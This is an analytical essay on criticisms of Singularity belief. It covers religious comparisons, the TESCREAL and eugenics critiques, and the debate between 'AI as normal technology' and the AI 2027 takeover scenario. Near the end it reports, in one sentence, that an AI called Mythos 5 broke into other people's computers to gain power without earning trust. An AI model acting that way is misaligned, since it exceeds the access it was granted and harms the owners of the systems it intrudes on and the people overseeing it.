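Some Protestants believe in the Rapture, the moment when Jesus will take the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds" in *The Cassini Division* (1998). The comparison was already familiar inside the movement, as May had written an essay called "Rapture of the Future" for the Extropians' list in about 1993. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the Singularity was a religious vision, not a scientific one. He thought engineers should work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead.

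In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which people will live there. He found all three in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In their books, the body is the source of alienation because it learns slowly and dies, and cyberspace is the new world, where uploaded minds will live forever. Both writers also expect that simulating the dead closely enough will resurrect them. They rely on evolution, rather than God, to guarantee that all this will happen.

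Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, examined the influence of these ideas. In a survey he promoted on robotics websites, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one book about them. A 2007 report by a committee of the US Congress discussed the Singularity and cited Kurzweil. Geraci contrasted this with Japan, where followers of Shinto find spiritual power in ordinary objects and priests held ceremonies for newly installed factory robots. People there could welcome robots without any promise of escaping the body. He also stressed that the books shape public debate and funding whether or not their predictions are accurate.

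Other writers apply the religious reading to both camps. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, compares the optimists to postmillennialists, who believe people will bring about a golden age by gradual effort. It classes the pessimists' expectation of extinction as apocalyptic thinking. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, thought most Singularitarians expected to be among the lucky few who merged with superintelligence. Moravec came close to describing damnation for the rest when he warned that those who stayed too long on "slow Earth" might be eaten. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's reading to the present AI boom, and the National Catholic Reporter has collected examples of increasingly religious language from Silicon Valley.

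Kurzweil responded to the comparison with religion at the Singularity Summit of 2008. According to *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), a report of the exchange, he said that the idea "did not start from religion" but from more than thirty years of research on technology trends. He granted that the Singularity would achieve some of what religions had sought, such as putting off death, and said that people had invented reasons why death was good when they had no means of delaying it. He has also joked about the likeness, including in *The Singularity Is Near* a picture of himself as a street prophet announcing the end. But Geraci points out that Kurzweil has called his own work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion, so the comparison does not come only from his critics.

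In his talk notes, Vinge (2010) described another route to the Singularity, "Digital Gaia", in which tiny networked sensors and processors fill the environment and people's bodies. He wrote that if this resembled any religion, it would be animism, the belief that spirits live in natural things. He saw religious analogies everywhere, because technology had begun to bear on the deepest questions about the mind.

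In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the three Singularity schools, Yudkowsky listed "Apocalyptism" as a dreaded fourth meaning of the term, which people invent after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. It has no premises that anyone could check. When Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. He compared this to dismissing goblins in the closet because only children believe in them, instead of opening the closet to look. Whether an AI could keep improving itself depends on facts about algorithms, which people's hopes for immortality don't change.

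An outsider can still use the resemblance to religion to judge how much weight to give the believers' confidence. Suppose someone who has studied the technical arguments gives the Singularity a 20 per cent chance, then learns that thousands of clever people expect it. Suppose also that such a movement would have a 90 per cent chance of forming if the Singularity were coming. If it would have only a 10 per cent chance of forming otherwise, their estimate should rise to 69 per cent. If the wish to escape death would produce such a movement 60 per cent of the time even without a coming Singularity, their estimate should rise only to 27 per cent. The resemblance is therefore a reason to give the believers' enthusiasm less weight, but not to go below the 20 per cent that the technical arguments supported.

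Comparing these expectations with religious millennialism can help people notice their own mistakes. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter by Hughes, argues that millennial habits of mind lead people to misjudge the size of a risk or to become fatalistic about it. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* applies a similar idea to Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for climate change. The essay suggests that implicit religious narratives led him to exaggerate the danger of AI relative to climate change. But climate scientists also warn of a ruined world and ask people to change their ways, and their evidence is good, so the form of a warning does not show whether it is true.

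Bringsjord et al. (2011) raise an objection that does bear on whether belief in the Singularity is true. They call the belief fideistic, meaning that people hold it on faith and without adequate reasons, and they note that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz disapproved of fideism. Answering this objection requires evidence. By 2026 there was far more evidence for highly capable AI than in 2011, but still none for a runaway intelligence explosion.

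The religious reading is a stronger objection to the augmentation camp, which offers believers what they most want. Wishful thinking is a weaker explanation for why people expect a machine to kill them, though they may enjoy feeling that they are the few who understand.

### Origins, money and eugenics

Dale Carrico, an American scholar of rhetoric, coined the term "superlative" for futurism that turns ordinary technical progress into something absolute, so that better medicine becomes immortality and better manufacturing becomes the end of scarcity. In October 2007, a reader signing as "Utilitarian" commented on Carrico's blog post *The Superlative Summary* (2007), restating Carrico's case in ten points and answering them.

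The reader conceded that literal immortality was impossible in this universe, that enthusiasts for nanotechnology neglected politics, and that Goertzel had been making overconfident forecasts for years. But the reader did not consider the resemblance between Singularitarians' motives and religious ones a reason to dismiss them. People use homeopathy and antibiotics for similar reasons, but only antibiotics cure infections.

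Another commenter, jimf, replied that nobody inside the movement was examining its claims impartially. He recalled that a member of the SL4 list wrote in 2004 that he had almost destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to program an AI, and said that nobody there had found this outrageous. "Utilitarian" agreed that the danger had been practically zero, but said that Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel criticised one another's ideas, unlike the followers of a single guru. When asked what probability he meant by "extremely, extremely dubious", jimf said that a number would only give a false sense of precision. His warning about made-up figures is fair, but nobody can judge how much money to spend on the risk without at least a rough estimate.

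In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres widened the political criticism to seven movements, whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a modern philosophy, associated with Goertzel, in which minds spread through the universe. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, rich donors and a vision of paradise through AGI, and that this vision descends from British and American eugenics. They also argue that eugenicist attitudes persist and lead AI companies to harm marginalised people and concentrate power while promising to benefit humanity.

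Some of their evidence is strong. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks considered the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. He had sent a racist email to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023. There is also evidence of shared members and money. The Extropians' list brought many of these people together, and Peter Thiel helped to fund both the Singularity Summit and DeepMind.

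Hughes had already answered the charge of eugenics in 2012. He wrote that almost all transhumanists defend people's freedom to make their own reproductive choices, whereas the old eugenicists supported forced sterilisation and worse. Most transhumanists also prefer genetic therapies that could be available to everyone over breeding for better traits. The distinction matters but does not fully answer the criticism, because a market can rank future children by expected IQ without help from the state, and embryo screening has made this a practical question.

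An idea's origins also can't show whether it is true. The statistician Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, and geneticists of every political opinion still use his methods.

Another reply is that the acronym groups together people who oppose each other. Yudkowsky wants governments to outlaw what Altman is trying to build. Hughes is a left-wing critic of the libertarian Extropians, and many effective altruists fund malaria nets. Torres regards the fight over AI as a family quarrel, because both sides believe that AGI could bring either utopia or extinction. That may be a useful description of a shared culture, but it is a poor guide to members' actions if one cannot tell from membership whether someone will found an AI company or campaign to close one.

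The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, extends the criticism to space colonies and immortality in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that these visions reduce political problems to technical ones, make money for their promoters, and offer an escape from death. According to Religion News Service, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as those who predict salvation.

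The Singularity Summit helped DeepMind, which gives Becker's claim some support. But the heads of the leading American AI companies all declined to sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which suggests they did not see it as free advertising. Becker's claim is also about the effects of a warning, and a correct warning can have bad effects.

The eugenics charge mainly concerns the augmentation camp, while the accusation of hype mainly concerns those who expect unfriendly superintelligence. Another of Gebru and Torres's arguments strengthens the case for worrying about AI. They say that nobody can test an AGI for safety as engineers test a bridge, because a system meant to do everything has no defined job to test it against. They conclude that developers should build systems with definite tasks. Someone who fears unfriendly AI could accept both points.

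### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the second shared assumption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, may change society profoundly, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish the invention of a method from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Even if a model improves within months, a hospital or court may need years to decide what to do with it.

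Electric motors, for instance, did little for factories at first, because owners had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the floor to suit the flow of work. The change took about forty years. Safety concerns also slow adoption. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

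Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, the economy would gain less than 1 per cent.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They focus on power, the ability to change the world, and argue that people have gained it through tools and institutions while their brains stayed the same. In their view, an AI would not gain power merely by being clever, because organisations would want to see it work reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They want governments to make society more resilient, for example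 by improving defences against cyberattacks, rather than try to restrict AI to a few trusted developers.

This gradualism differs from the augmentation camp's. Kurzweil and Pearce expect human minds to improve gradually until they are superhuman, which would still be a Singularity. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Engelbart, expect ordinary people to gain better tools without altering their brains. They think slow change gives laws, companies and professions time to adapt, while the augmentation camp sees it as time to upgrade people.

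*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years, most directly opposes this view. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had worked on the scenario, replied in July 2025 that people were adopting AI much faster than their institutions allowed, with doctors and other professionals already consulting chatbots on their own initiative. Adoption by hospitals and courts also matters less if the crucial use of AI is inside the companies that build it.

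Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. In November 2025 they and the scenario's authors published a list of points they agreed on. Both sides thought that AI would be a normal technology until it could do practically everything human experts can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not yet control critical systems. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when such a system will appear.

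Events in 2026 partly support each side. Companies that use Claude have often had to reorganise jobs around it, as factory owners did with electric motors. But AI spread very quickly through the AI companies, and an intelligence explosion could begin there while most hospitals were still writing their AI policies. Slow adoption also limits only what people choose to give an AI. It doesn't stop an AI from taking more without having to earn anyone's trust, as Mythos 5 did when it broke into other people's computers.

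If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the unfriendly-AI camp loses more than the augmentation camp. It would have no urgent reason to demand a worldwide halt, and nobody would be about to build the kind of system it fears could suddenly take over. The augmentation camp would keep its tools and its gradual pace, but it would have to stop expecting people to become superhuman.
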